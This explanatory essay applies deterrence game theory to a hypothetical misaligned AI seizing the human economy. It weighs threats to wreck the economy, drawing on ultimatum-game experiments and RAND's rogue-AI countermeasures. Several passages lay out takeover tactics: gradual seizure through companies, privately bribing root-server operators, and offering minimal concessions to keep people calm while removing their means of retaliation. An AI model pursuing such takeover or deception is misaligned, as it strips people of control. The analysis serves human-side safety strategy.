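# Self-destructive threats, doomsday machines and dead-hand systems as deterrents against AI

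## The situation and the basic ideas of deterrence

Deterrence means persuading another party not to do something by making the act look worse to that party than holding back. Strategists worked out most of the theory during the Cold War, with nuclear-armed governments in mind. More recently, a few writers have begun to use the same tools to study conflict between humans and artificial intelligence. One question is whether people could stop an AI that was about to take over the human economy by threatening to wreck the economy first. That would be a self-destructive threat, one that would badly damage the people making it if they carried it out. Little has been written about this exact case, and most of what anyone can say about it comes by analogy from nuclear strategy and general game theory.

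### An AI that can trade or seize

The AI to be deterred is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with those of the people it affects, though it need not be hostile to anyone. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) uses the stock example of a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and therefore wants zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Similarly, an AI can trade with humans for what it wants, or it can seize their whole economy, including power stations, chip plants and ports, by force or deceit. Humans may be unable to prevent a seizure, but they can still wreck much of what the AI would seize.

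Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, explains why anyone would resort to such a threat. Humans have leverage over an AI because it needs what they supply and because they can inflict losses on it if bargaining breaks down. Mohseni assumes that AI needs humans less as it grows more capable. If it stops needing them at all, their only leverage is the ability to inflict losses, which Mohseni advises people to preserve. Wrecking the economy is an extreme way of inflicting them.

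*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) distinguishes low-power, moderate-power and high-power AI systems. People don't need to deter a low-power system, because they can simply switch it off, and they can't deter a high-power one, because it runs no risk in a fight. The wide range between is made up of moderate-power systems, which have some chance of escaping human control but for which all-out conflict could go badly. A threat to wreck the economy is suited to deterring these systems. It might also work against slightly more powerful ones, since an AI that could outfight any army may still run on an electricity grid that people can break.

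Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player, much as models of war treat a country as a single player. Millions of copies of one system behave like one decision-maker if they share the same goals and can coordinate, so "the AI" can mean one system or several acting together. This simplification may fail. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists miscoordination and open conflict among the main ways in which groups of AI agents go wrong. A group may also contain one member that cares very little about the state of the economy. If that member can start a seizure alone, humans have to deter that member.

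Events in late 2026 have made the question less hypothetical. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these results helped to change the mind of Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In an interview on 16 November, published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover within the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He was speaking as a private citizen, and the figure is a personal judgement that no one can check. A deterrent has to work before a takeover, which Christiano described in a lecture quoted at length in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control, and a person who tried to stop them would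 do no better than a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

### Threats, promises and belief

Strategists distinguish deterrence from compellence, which uses threats to make another party do something or stop something it has already begun. A "beware of the dog" sign is a deterrent, while a landlord who gives a tenant until Friday to pay or leave is using compellence. Slantchev (2014) observes in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, that a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely while the other side decides whether to test it, but a compellent threat with no deadline invites endless delay. The two can overlap in practice. The Modern War Institute gives the example of President Kennedy's 1962 blockade of Cuba, which was meant to keep further missiles out and also added weight to his demand that the Soviets remove those already there. A threat to wreck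 the economy if the AI seizes it is deterrence, but the same threat would be compellence if it were made to get the economy back after the AI had seized it.

A second distinction, which *Beyond deterrence (2023)* traces to the strategist Glenn Snyder in 1961, separates punishment from denial. Punishment threatens a loss greater than anything the offender could gain, as a heavy parking fine does. Denial makes the offender unlikely to gain from the offence. Swan's example in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* is securing a car against thieves. Wrecking one's own economy doesn't fit neatly into either category. It takes away the prize, which resembles denial, but a lock protects a car without any further decision by the owner. The threat to wreck is more like an owner's vow to burn the car if anybody steals it. It has the weakness of punishment, because the owner must still decide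 to carry it out after the theft.

A threat is a pledge to penalise the other party if it misbehaves, such as by withholding ice cream if the children fight in the back seat. A promise is a pledge to reward the other party if it behaves, such as with a bonus for finishing a job by June. Slantchev notes that a threat burdens its maker only when it fails, and a promise only when it succeeds. Deterrence needs both, because a threat gives the other party no reason to behave unless behaving leads to a better outcome. Salib and Goldstein see a difficulty in applying this to AI, because under present law a misaligned AI can expect its owners to shut it down or retrain it whatever it does, so a further penalty for bad behaviour adds little.

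A threat's credibility is the target's estimate of the probability that the threatener will carry it out if the target defies it. A parent who threatens to turn round on the drive to a family holiday has a credibility problem, because the children know that the parent would lose the holiday too. Commitment is a step taken beforehand that prevents someone from backing out of a threat or promise, or attaches a penalty to doing so. A smoker who promises to quit commits herself by handing a friend £500 to give away if she lights another cigarette.

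### The payoffs and the two-thirds condition

Some illustrative numbers make the problem easier to handle. Nobody has measured what an AI would gain from seizing an economy, but the argument depends more on the ranking and rough proportions of the figures than on their exact values.

| Outcome | Payoff to the AI | Payoff to humans |
|---|---|---|
| The AI trades | 40 | 60 |
| The AI seizes the economy and humans wreck it | 10 | 5 |
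| The AI seizes the economy intact and kills humans | 100 | 0 |
| The AI seizes the economy intact and keeps humans poor | 100 | 20 |
| The AI seizes the economy intact and keeps humans comfortable | 100 | 45 |

The numbers can be compared only within a column, because the AI's 40 and the humans' 60 are on different scales. The table also leaves out the resources the AI gives up to keep people alive. In Mohseni's model, every unit of resources left to humans is a loss to an AI that neither needs humans nor cares about them, so an AI that kept people comfortable would get somewhat less than 100.

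Let *p* be the credibility of the threat. If the AI seizes the economy, it expects to end up with ruins with probability *p* and with an intact economy otherwise. On average, seizure is therefore worth

10*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 90*p*.

Trade is worth 40 and seizure is worth 100 − 90*p*, so the AI does better by trading when *p* is more than two thirds. It seizes at even odds, when seizure is worth 55, but trades when *p* is 80% and seizure is worth 28.

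The numerator, 60, is what the AI forgoes by trading instead of seizing everything, and the denominator, 90, is what it loses if humans carry out the threat. If trade were worth 70 to the AI, a credibility of just over one third would be enough to deter it. If the AI could salvage 30 from the ruins instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 60/70, about 86%. If the ruins were worth 40 or more, even a threat to wreck the economy that was certain to be carried out could not deter the AI, because it would do at least as well from the ruins as from trade.

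Two thirds is a high probability, and nuclear deterrence usually requires a lower one because a government that contemplates a nuclear attack risks losing its own country as well as the prize. Replacing the 10 with −1,000 to reflect that loss lowers the required probability to 60/1,100, between 5% and 6%. The nuclear analogy can mislead here because the AI in this game risks only the prize and keeps something even in the worst case. A small chance of retaliation will therefore not deter it.

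The threshold applies to what the AI believes, so a convincing bluff will deter it, while a real capability will not if the AI doubts it. The AI may doubt that humans would try to wreck the economy, or that the attempt would succeed. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that humans would try and an 80% chance that they would succeed if they did, the threat's credibility is 64%, just short of the threshold. Deterrence also depends on whether the AI trusts humans to honour the trade. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will, and expects nothing if they don't, then trade is worth 20 to it and *p* has to exceed 80/90, or 89%.

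Mohseni derives an inequality of the same form in a different way. For an AI that no longer needs humans, leaving them a share of the economy is better than a breakdown in bargaining only if that share is smaller than the loss humans can impose, measured as a fraction of what the AI could produce if it controlled everything. In the illustrative game, the AI forgoes 60 out of 100 by trading, and its average loss from the threat is 90*p* out of 100, so *p* must exceed two thirds, as before. Mohseni adds that the loss humans can impose falls towards zero as a fraction of the AI's potential output if the AI's productive power grows faster than the damage humans can do. A threat that deters one generation of AI might therefore fail against a later one, even if the humans making it are just as determined.

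### Working out the last move first

The two-thirds condition specifies how credible the threat must be, but not how credible it would be to an AI that can reason about the people making it. The standard way to answer that question is backward induction. This method starts with the last move in the game and works out what the player making it would choose, then works out what the player before would choose, given that they can foresee that last move.

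Slantchev demonstrates the method on a small crisis between two states. If both escalate, each gets −5. If only one escalates, it gets 1 and the other gets −1, and if neither does, both get 0. State A moves first, and state B sees A's move before choosing its own. Suppose B announces that it will escalate no matter what. If A believes this, its best choice is to hold back, and B never has to carry out its threat. That pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither side could gain by changing its own plan alone. But if A escalates anyway, B gets −5 by escalating and −1 by giving way, so it gives way. A can foresee this, so it escalates and gets 1. B's announcement therefore fails a stricter test, subgame perfect equilibrium, which Slantchev credits to Reinhard Selten. This test requires every player's plan to remain the best choice at every point in the game, including points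 that the players never expect to reach.

In the game with the AI, the AI moves first and either trades or seizes. Trade ends the game. After a seizure, humans choose between wrecking the economy and leaving it intact. Backward induction starts with this human choice. Only the human column of the table matters here, since the seizure has already happened. Humans compare the 5 they would get from wrecking the economy with what they expect to get from leaving it intact, and choose the better option. If they would wreck it, the AI compares 40 from trading with 10 from seizing, and trades. If they would leave it intact, the AI compares 40 with 100 and seizes.

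Thompson solves a game that is the closest published match to this problem. The AI first trades or steals, and humans then either sanction it or do nothing, which is the same order of moves as here. The AI's payoffs also rank as they do here, with unpunished theft best, then trade, then punished theft. If imposing the sanction would leave humans better off than tolerating the theft, they will impose it, and the AI foresees this and trades. If it would leave them worse off, they do nothing and the AI steals. However, Thompson's humans recover their stolen zinc when they punish the AI, whereas humans who punish it by wrecking their own economy recover nothing.

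The order of moves is an assumption. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question (2026)* lets the human side strike before the AI has done anything, so each side's fear of the other can start the fight. Salib and Goldstein also allow both sides to attack, and they conclude that under present law both probably would. Leaving out pre-emption lets us study the threat to wreck the economy by itself, but it ignores the possibility that one side might attack before the threat has any effect.

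When both sides know each other's payoffs and one option is clearly better for humans, backward induction yields a credibility of either 0 or 1. Values in between, such as two thirds, arise when the AI is unsure how humans rank the outcomes or whether a human will make the last move. A machine might make it instead. Slantchev cites the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which an atomic explosion on Soviet territory sets off automatically. In the simplest version, where humans make the last move, credibility depends on whether they compare the 5 with the 0, the 20 or the 45.

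## Why a threat to wreck one's own economy is hard to believe

A threat to wreck the economy is believable if humans expect the AI to kill them after it seizes everything, because the ruins are worth 5 to them and death is worth 0. The AI foresees that they would carry out the threat, so it trades with them instead, and they get 60. But if humans expect the AI to keep them alive, whether in poverty (20) or in comfort (45), wrecking the economy would make them worse off. They would leave it intact, so the AI doesn't believe the threat and seizes everything.

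In practice people would be unsure what the AI would do to them. Suppose they think it will kill them with probability *d* and keep them poor otherwise. Leaving the economy intact is then worth 20(1 − *d*), which is less than the 5 they get from wrecking it only if *d* is above 75%. If the AI would keep them comfortable rather than poor, *d* has to exceed 89%. On these numbers, even people who thought there was a 70% chance that the AI would kill everyone would do better to leave the economy intact.

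The 5 may also be too high. An AI that salvages something from the ruins could go on to kill the survivors. If the chance of that is one half, the ruins are worth only 2.5 to humans. That is still better than certain death, so the threat remains credible against a murderous AI, but it takes even less to persuade people not to carry it out.

### The cheapest offer that empties the threat

The AI has another option besides the three fates in the table. It can seize the economy and leave humans 6, slightly more than the 5 they would have in the ruins. Humans who compare the two will not wreck anything, and the AI keeps nearly all of its 100. Unless humans have bound themselves beforehand to carry out the threat, it therefore protects only their bare survival, not the rest of the 60 they would have had from trade. Bare survival is still much better than extinction, and the threat gives an AI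 that would otherwise have killed everyone a reason not to.

Humans could raise this floor by making the ruins more liveable. Stores of food and seed, hand pumps and small local generators might raise the ruins' value to people from 5 to 15, and the AI would then have to leave people a little more than 15. If the ruins were worth 25 to people, even an AI that meant to keep them poor would face a believable threat, because they would prefer the ruins to poverty, which is worth only 20. But the preparations have to be useless to the AI. If it could run its own machines on the generators, the ruins would be worth more to it too, and the threat would have to be more believable to deter it.

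### Whether humans would believe the AI

An offer of 6 is only a promise, and humans have to decide whether to believe it. Let *r* be the probability that the AI keeps its word, and suppose that it kills everyone if it doesn't. An offer of *x* is then worth *rx*, and people leave the economy alone if *rx* is more than 5. They will accept an offer of 6 only if *r* is above 83%, an offer of 20 only if it is above 25%, and an offer of 45 only if it is above 11%. An AI that people distrust can therefore make up for it by offering more. Even people who think there is an 85% chance that the AI is lying should accept the promise of a comfortable life.

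There are good reasons for such deep distrust. Mohseni borrows an idea from the political scientists Fearon and Powell, who study why states go to war: a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep the present bargain later, which can tempt the weakening side to strike first. An AI that has just seized an economy is in this position. It may need people for a few years to maintain the grid and work the mines, which gives it a reason to feed them. Once its own machines can do the work, it no longer has that reason to keep the bargain. If people expect this, an offer of 6 now looks to them like 0 later, and the threat to wreck the economy becomes believable again.

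Thompson argues that some AIs would spare people without having promised anything. A superintelligent AI that is patient and has no rivals can take more in the future if humans keep producing. It therefore does best to take some of their output and leave them enough to continue, as a self-interested autocrat does with taxpayers. In Thompson's account, the very worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot impose credible sanctions, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is short-sighted. If Thompson is right, people are more likely to survive, but their threat is harder to believe, because people who expect such an autocrat have no reason to wreck their own economy. The argument also depends on humans producing something the AI wants, so it does not apply to Mohseni's AI once that AI stops needing them.

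People might also wait and see. As long as they can still wreck the economy, they lose little by leaving it intact for another month, because they can act if the killing starts. This makes them less likely to act on the day of the seizure, and it gives the AI a strong reason to spend the month keeping everybody comfortable while it removes their means of wrecking anything. After that, they can no longer punish the AI for breaking its promise. By this reasoning they should act just before they lose the means, but they might not recognize that moment, which could be a routine software update to the machines that control the grid.

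### Seizure in small steps

The simple game has a single move called "seize", but a real takeover might happen gradually. Suppose an AI first runs a port's freight schedules because it does the job better than people did. It then buys control of a grid operator through a chain of companies, and later replaces the engineers who know how to shut down the chip plants. People's position might slip from 60 to 58, then to 55, then to 51. At each stage they would still have more than the 5 they would be left with after wrecking the economy, so it would not make sense to wreck it over the few points they had just lost. By the time they had fallen close to 5, they might no longer be able to wreck it.

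Each of these steps would also look like ordinary business. The people who had to carry out the threat would need to agree that a seizure was under way, while some of them argued that the AI had only bought a company. Threatening to respond to the first small step would be no more believable, because nobody would wreck their own economy over a port.

### The evidence that people punish at their own expense

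The analysis so far assumes that humans act only on what they stand to gain or lose. Real people often don't, and economists have used the ultimatum game to measure how often. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split, and if they reject it, both get nothing. Backward induction predicts that the responder will accept any positive amount, so the proposer will offer as little as possible. The AI's offer of 6 follows the same logic.

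People do not play the ultimatum game this way. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that proposers offer 40–50% of the money on average, and that responders almost always accept such offers. Acceptance rates quickly approach zero when the offer is below 20%. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers turned down an offer of 30%. If people felt the same way about an AI that had taken their economy and left them a pittance, they might well wreck the economy out of anger, and the AI would have to allow for that.

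Most of these experiments used small sums, so responders lost little by rejecting an offer in anger. Cameron's *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* reports on games with Indonesian university students in 1994, in which the largest sum was about three times what a participant spent in a month. Proposers offered roughly the same share as they did with small sums. Responders accepted 90% of offers at the highest stakes, compared with 69% in a group that played a second round for the original small sum. After adjusting for differences in the offers, Cameron estimated that responders were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a given share at the highest stakes, which was barely statistically significant. Some people still refused, including a student with very little money who turned down 41,000 rupiah, about as much as he spent in a month.

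In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues ran the game in Indian villages, varied the stakes by a factor of 1,000, and encouraged proposers to make low offers so that responders would have plenty to reject. According to the summary *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games* (2015), responders rejected more than a quarter of the offers when the sum was about a month's income, but only one in 24 when it was about a year's income.

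These rates are far too low to deter the AI in the illustrative game. If the AI put the chance that humans would wreck the economy out of spite at one quarter, seizure would still be worth 77.5 to it, against 40 from trade. At one in 24, seizure would be worth about 96. No experiment has put lives at stake, so the comparison is loose and could be wrong in either direction. People may be less willing to wreck an economy than to reject an offer, because they would lose their own heating and hospitals and everybody else's, while a responder gives up only money that was never his and harms one stranger. On the other hand, they might demand more from an AI that had stolen from them than from a stranger sharing out a windfall. A sense of entitlement does affect proposers in these games. Güth and Kocher report that proposers split the money less equally when they have earned their role, for example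 by doing well in a quiz.

Another group of students in Cameron's experiment played for imaginary money. They accepted only 55% of offers, compared with 90% for real money at the same nominal stakes. People seem to be more willing to punish when it costs them nothing. A public vow to wreck the economy, or an opinion poll in which most citizens approve of doing so, is much more like playing for imaginary money than for real money, and an AI that knew this research would discount both.

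It also matters who makes the offer. In the brain-imaging study *Money talks*, participants rejected 34% of proposals from humans but only 18% of those from computers, counting fair and unfair proposals together. People may resent a bad offer less when they see no intention behind it. They could easily see intention in a seizure planned by an AI, so this result may not apply there. The AI could exploit timing more directly, for example by keeping shops open for the first week to give people time to calm down. Güth and Kocher cite one experiment in which an enforced cooling-off period made responders less likely to reject unfair offers, and another in which a tight time limit made them more likely to, though that effect faded with repetition.

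Spite might get people a better deal even where it can't prevent a seizure. Güth and Kocher note that proposers who want as much money as possible do best by offering around 40% or an equal split, because lower offers are rejected too often. An AI that wanted to keep the economy intact might likewise leave people 20 or 45, giving up little to make anger less likely. People would be far better off than with 6, but they would still have lost control of the economy.

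### What it would take to wreck an economy

Even a furious population needs a way to do the damage. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, examines three drastic measures that the United States might be able to take alone at short notice. The paper is about defeating an AI that has spread around the world and does not cover deterrence, but it is one of the few careful accounts of what such measures could do and how they would harm the people who used them.

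One option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States with pulses close to full strength, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The effect on computers is very uncertain, and nobody can find out how well the method works without trying it. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the field tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the launches for a first strike and retaliate with nuclear weapons.

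Vermeer treats damage to the power grid mainly as a terrible side effect, because humans would need power, computers and communications to go on fighting, but a deterrent would threaten that damage on purpose. A threat to spoil what the AI wants does not have to destroy the AI. A pulse that ruined the transmission lines but left the data centres standing would still take away much of what it wanted, so the method may suit deterrence better than war. The harm to humans would be the same either way, and if the pulse provoked a nuclear war, the ruins might be worth less than 5.

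Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but much of the harm could fall on people rather than the AI. Hospitals, banks, traffic control and emergency services all depend on the network. One method is to disable the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates readable names into numerical addresses. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer thinks it would probably slow traffic without stopping it.

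The remaining option is to release specialised AI tools that either copy themselves to use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, or find the rogue AI and delete it. These would do the least damage to everything else, and Vermeer thinks they are more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative. A program that could find and delete the rogue AI might need so much independence that its makers could no longer control it. Since these tools would leave factories and power stations standing, they hardly count as a threat to wreck the economy. If they worked, they would deter by making a seizure likely to fail.

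Even if the AI were certain that people would try to black out the grid, a 50% chance of success would fall short of the two-thirds threshold.

### The people who would have to agree

Several of these measures need many people to act together, and the AI could bribe any of them. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all twelve had to act, and each was 90% likely to do so regardless of what the others did, the chance that they all would is 0.9¹², or 28%. To reach the two-thirds threshold, each would have to be about 97% likely to act.

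The AI could privately offer a comfortable life to one operator instead of to everyone. He would then compare comfort for his own family with life in the ruins, and would weigh everyone else's fate only as far as he cared about them. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment in which a proposer divided money among himself, a responder who could veto the split, and a third player who had no say. Neither the proposer nor the responder seemed to care much about the third player, although participants in a later version, run through a newspaper, showed some concern. An AI could likewise make offers to the people with vetoes and ignore the rest.

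If any one person can carry out the threat alone, adding people makes it more believable rather than less. If ten such people are each 20% likely to act, independently of one another, the chance that at least one will is 89%, and the AI would have to buy off nearly all of them to be reasonably safe. But any of the ten might also wreck the economy by mistake, in a panic, or because someone has deceived them.

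### Taiwan's chip plants

A proposal about Taiwan shows the same difficulties without an AI. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposes that Taiwan deter a Chinese invasion by threatening to destroy the plants of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's most important chipmaker. China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020, so losing TSMC would cripple its high-tech industries in the middle of a war. Sweden made a similar threat about its iron-ore mines to deter Nazi Germany.

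McKinney and Harris concede that the challenge is to make China believe the threat. If the invasion succeeded, the people of Taiwan would still have to live on the island, and its largest industry would be worth more to them working than destroyed. China could make the threat even less believable by promising to leave the plants and their staff alone, just as the AI does with its offer of 6. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips for their missiles, so destroying the plants during the war would weaken the island's defence. It recommends an embargo on chip sales to China instead.

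McKinney and Harris propose several remedies. Taiwan's leaders could announce now that they would never let an enemy capture the industry, which would make it embarrassing to back down. The United States could plan to evacuate the engineers and give them refuge, which would make the destruction less harmful to some of the people best placed to carry it out. They also suggest an automatic mechanism that would destroy the plants once an invasion was confirmed, so that nobody in Taiwan would have to decide after the landing.

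## Committing in advance, and Kahn's doomsday machine

A mechanism that destroys the chip plants without human approval is an extreme version of the idea, made famous by the economist Thomas Schelling, that people in a conflict can gain by giving up options. If one side gives up the option of backing down before the other side moves, it removes the doubt about whether it will carry out its threat. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) mentions that a government can do this by stretching a "trip wire" across the enemy's path, staking the nation's honour on a response, or giving the weapons to whoever is most determined to use them.

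### Removing the retreat

Armies used to burn bridges behind them, and Hernán Cortés beached his ships in Mexico, so that soldiers who could not retreat would fight harder. Slantchev calculates the value of such a commitment in a version of his crisis game where both states choose at once. In the outcome he finds most plausible, each state escalates a fifth of the time and gets −0.2 on average. If state B first destroys its own option of giving way, state A knows that escalating would bring −5 to both, so A gives way and B gets 1. This works only if A can see that B has removed the option and B cannot restore it.

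Soldiers who have burned the bridge behind them fight because they cannot retreat. People who threaten to wreck their own economy to deter an AI can still back down, because the economy stays intact if they do nothing. To commit themselves, they would have to arrange for the economy to break down unless somebody kept acting to save it. For example, a power grid might shut down for good unless its operators entered a code every day. An AI could undo that commitment by learning the code, or by keeping the operators happy enough to go on entering it.

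A trip wire deals with the problem of small steps. The American troops in Western Europe during the Cold War were too few to stop the Red Army, but the Soviets could not have advanced without killing thousands of them. An attack would therefore have been unmistakable, and the United States would have wanted to respond even if it cared little about Europe. Slantchev reports Schelling's remark that the troops were there to die gloriously. A trip wire works only if the intruder cannot go around it and if crossing it makes the defenders want to fight. An AI could take over a port and then a grid operator without killing anyone. If a rule required certain engineers to stay in the control rooms, removing them would at least be an unmistakable step, but it would hardly justify wrecking an economy.

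The AI needs a way to retreat. In the *Iliad*, the Trojans keep trying to burn the ships of the Greeks besieging them, and Slantchev points out that success would have forced the Greeks to stay and fight. Humans who gave up their own means of retreat and also made trade impossible for the AI would leave it with nothing to lose.

### Handing the decision to someone else

People can also pass the decision to someone who will be less tempted to back down. An American president can tell a foreign government that he would gladly sign a generous treaty, but a more hawkish Congress would never ratify it. During the Cold War, some people seriously proposed giving West Germany direct control of NATO nuclear weapons, because the West Germans would be more willing than the Americans to use them against an army invading Germany.

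The delegate has to want to carry out the threat when the time comes, and the person who delegated the decision must be unable to take it back. The other side has to believe both. Slantchev notes that a dictator may refuse to believe that a legislature can bind a president.

In the illustrative game, a suitable delegate is someone who would rather live in a ruined economy than under the AI. That rules out anyone the AI could win over with a private offer of comfort. The safest choice is someone who values something the AI cannot supply, such as human independence for its own sake. But someone who values independence that highly might also decide that ordinary trade with an AI already threatens it, and so wreck the economy while the AI is behaving well.

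### Penalties and money spent beforehand

People can also make backing down worse for themselves while keeping the option to do it. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for leaders to show resolve. A leader ties his hands by doing something that will hurt him only if he backs down, such as making a televised vow that the public would despise him for breaking. He sinks costs by taking on an expense that he can't recover whatever happens, such as that of mobilising an army. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this brings a greater risk of war.

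Tying hands changes the last move in the game with the AI. Suppose humans expect the AI to keep them poor, so they would get 20 by leaving the economy intact and 5 by wrecking it. A penalty of more than 15 for leaving it intact makes them prefer to wreck it. With a penalty of 16, the AI would have to offer them just over 21 to leave it intact, instead of just over 5. If the AI meant to keep people comfortable, at 45, they would carry out the threat only if the penalty was above 40.

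The penalty may be hard to enforce after an AI has seized control. A president who breaks a vow may normally lose the next election, but after a seizure there may be no meaningful election. An AI in control of everything could also cancel a fine or keep a disgraced leader in office. The penalty therefore has to be one that the AI can neither cancel nor compensate the leader for.

Sinking costs doesn't change the last move, because the money is gone either way. It can only reveal which move people would make. Suppose the AI can't tell whether humans would accept poverty if it seized the economy or would stubbornly wreck the economy instead. People who would accept poverty get 60 from trade if the AI thinks they are stubborn and 20 otherwise, so they would spend up to 40 to seem stubborn. Stubborn people would spend up to 55, because without the display the AI would seize the economy, they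 would wreck it, and they would end up with 5. They can therefore prove their resolve by spending more than 40, but this leaves them with at most 20 of the 60 they wanted to protect.

### Reputation in a contest fought once

Schelling's example of staking national honour is the Formosa Resolution of 1955, in which Congress authorised the president to defend Taiwan. Breaking such a pledge harms a government if other countries will judge its later pledges by whether it kept this one. Reputation matters to a government that expects to make more threats, but even then the argument from reputation is harder to justify than it looks.

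Reinhard Selten, who devised the subgame-perfect test for empty threats, showed why in 1978 with his chain-store paradox. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war. The chain gets 5 in a town where no rival opens, 2 where it shares and 0 where it fights. The intuitive strategy is to fight the first few rivals to deter the rest. But in the twentieth town there is nobody left to deter, so the chain will share and the rival will open. The nineteenth rival can foresee this, so a price war in that town would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. The chain therefore shares everywhere and collects 40. If it had fought in three towns and deterred the other 17 rivals, it would have collected 85. Selten accepted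 the logic but said that in the chain's position he would fight anyway.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson explained in 1982 how fighting could be rational after all. They supposed that rivals see a small chance that the chain prefers price wars to sharing the market. A chain that dislikes price wars can then profit by fighting early, because rivals remain unsure what it prefers and stay away until near the end. In their model, the chance needed to deter the first challenger is *b*ⁿ, where *b* is the chance needed in a single contest and *n* is the number of contests.

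If the AI would keep people poor, the illustrative payoffs fit this model and *b* is two thirds. If ten different AIs had to decide in turn whether to seize an economy, a 2% chance that humans really preferred ruins to poverty would be enough to deter the first. With five AIs, the chance would have to be about 13%, and with one, two thirds.

People can't build a reputation for wrecking their own economy by doing it repeatedly. If they carried out the threat once, they would have little left for that reputation to protect, and if they failed to carry it out, they would probably not face a second seizure. They might build a reputation on smaller matters, for instance by promptly shutting down profitable AI systems that misbehave, which should slightly raise the AI's estimate of how likely they are to carry out the larger threat. But the ultimatum experiments in India suggest that firmness over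 small stakes is a poor guide to firmness over large ones.

### Seeming irrational

Schelling observes that threats often fail to control madmen and small children, and a sane person can sometimes exploit this. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) describes a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber can see that threats are now pointless, so he has a reason to leave. This works because the robber watches the man take the drug and knows what it does.

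The drug defeats someone else's threat, but making one's own threat believable takes a more specific kind of madness. Humans would have to seem mad enough to wreck the economy after a seizure by the AI, yet sane enough to leave it alone while the AI keeps trading, because otherwise the AI gains nothing from restraint. A lone dictator with a violent record might manage this. It would be much harder for a government that works through committees, publishes its budgets and has left decades of sensible memos that an AI could read.

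### Whether anyone can sincerely intend to do it

These devices would be unnecessary if people could sincerely decide to retaliate. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, asks whether a rational and decent person can do that. He imagines a defender who correctly believes that only a real intention to retaliate is likely to prevent a terrible wrong, because the other side would see through a bluff. The intention would very likely succeed. The retaliation would do about as much harm as the wrong, or less, and much of that harm would fall on innocent people. Once the wrong had happened, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

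Kavka is mostly concerned with morality, but there is a parallel puzzle about rationality, which MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out for an agent whose only wish is to keep the total harm low. It rests on four premises:

1. A rational agent does whatever best serves its aims.
2. Forming a real intention to retaliate best serves this agent's aims, because it will probably prevent the attack.
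3. Retaliating after an attack would not serve those aims, because it would only add to the harm.
4. A rational agent cannot intend to do what it knows it will have conclusive reason not to do.

Together they imply that the agent ought to form an intention that it is unable to form.

Kavka later invented a less gruesome case, which *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) retells. A wealthy scholar will pay you a million dollars at midnight if you intend, at that moment, to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting damage. The scholar is very good at reading intentions, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. By morning you will have no reason to drink. You know this at midnight, so it is hard to see how you could intend to.

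Kavka concludes that a good and rational defender can acquire the intention to retaliate only by becoming a different sort of person, not just by making a determined pledge. He might do this through a programme of re-education that leaves him vengeful. Kavka calls this corrupting oneself and thinks it could be the right thing to do. He compares it to handing the decision to a zealot or a machine, except that the defender hands it to his own future self.

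One objection is that a good man would probably fail to corrupt himself and would do better to bluff. Kavka replies that the man can bluff while he tries to change, and that if the danger is great enough, even a small chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. A country could do something similar by choosing and training crews who would really carry out the order, but those crews would be dangerous in a false alarm because they would carry out the order then too.

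David Gauthier denies that retaliating would be irrational. As MacIntosh reconstructs his 1984 argument, adopting the intention to retaliate is rational because it serves the agent's aims, and an action that carries out a rationally adopted intention is itself rational. The agent should therefore retaliate, even though nothing good will come of it. Gauthier would also drink the toxin. He says most people would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in their mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin at eight, if that were the only way to get the million. He argues that if it is rational to accept a night of misery as well as a day's illness, it must be rational simply to decide to drink the toxin and sleep in one's own bed.

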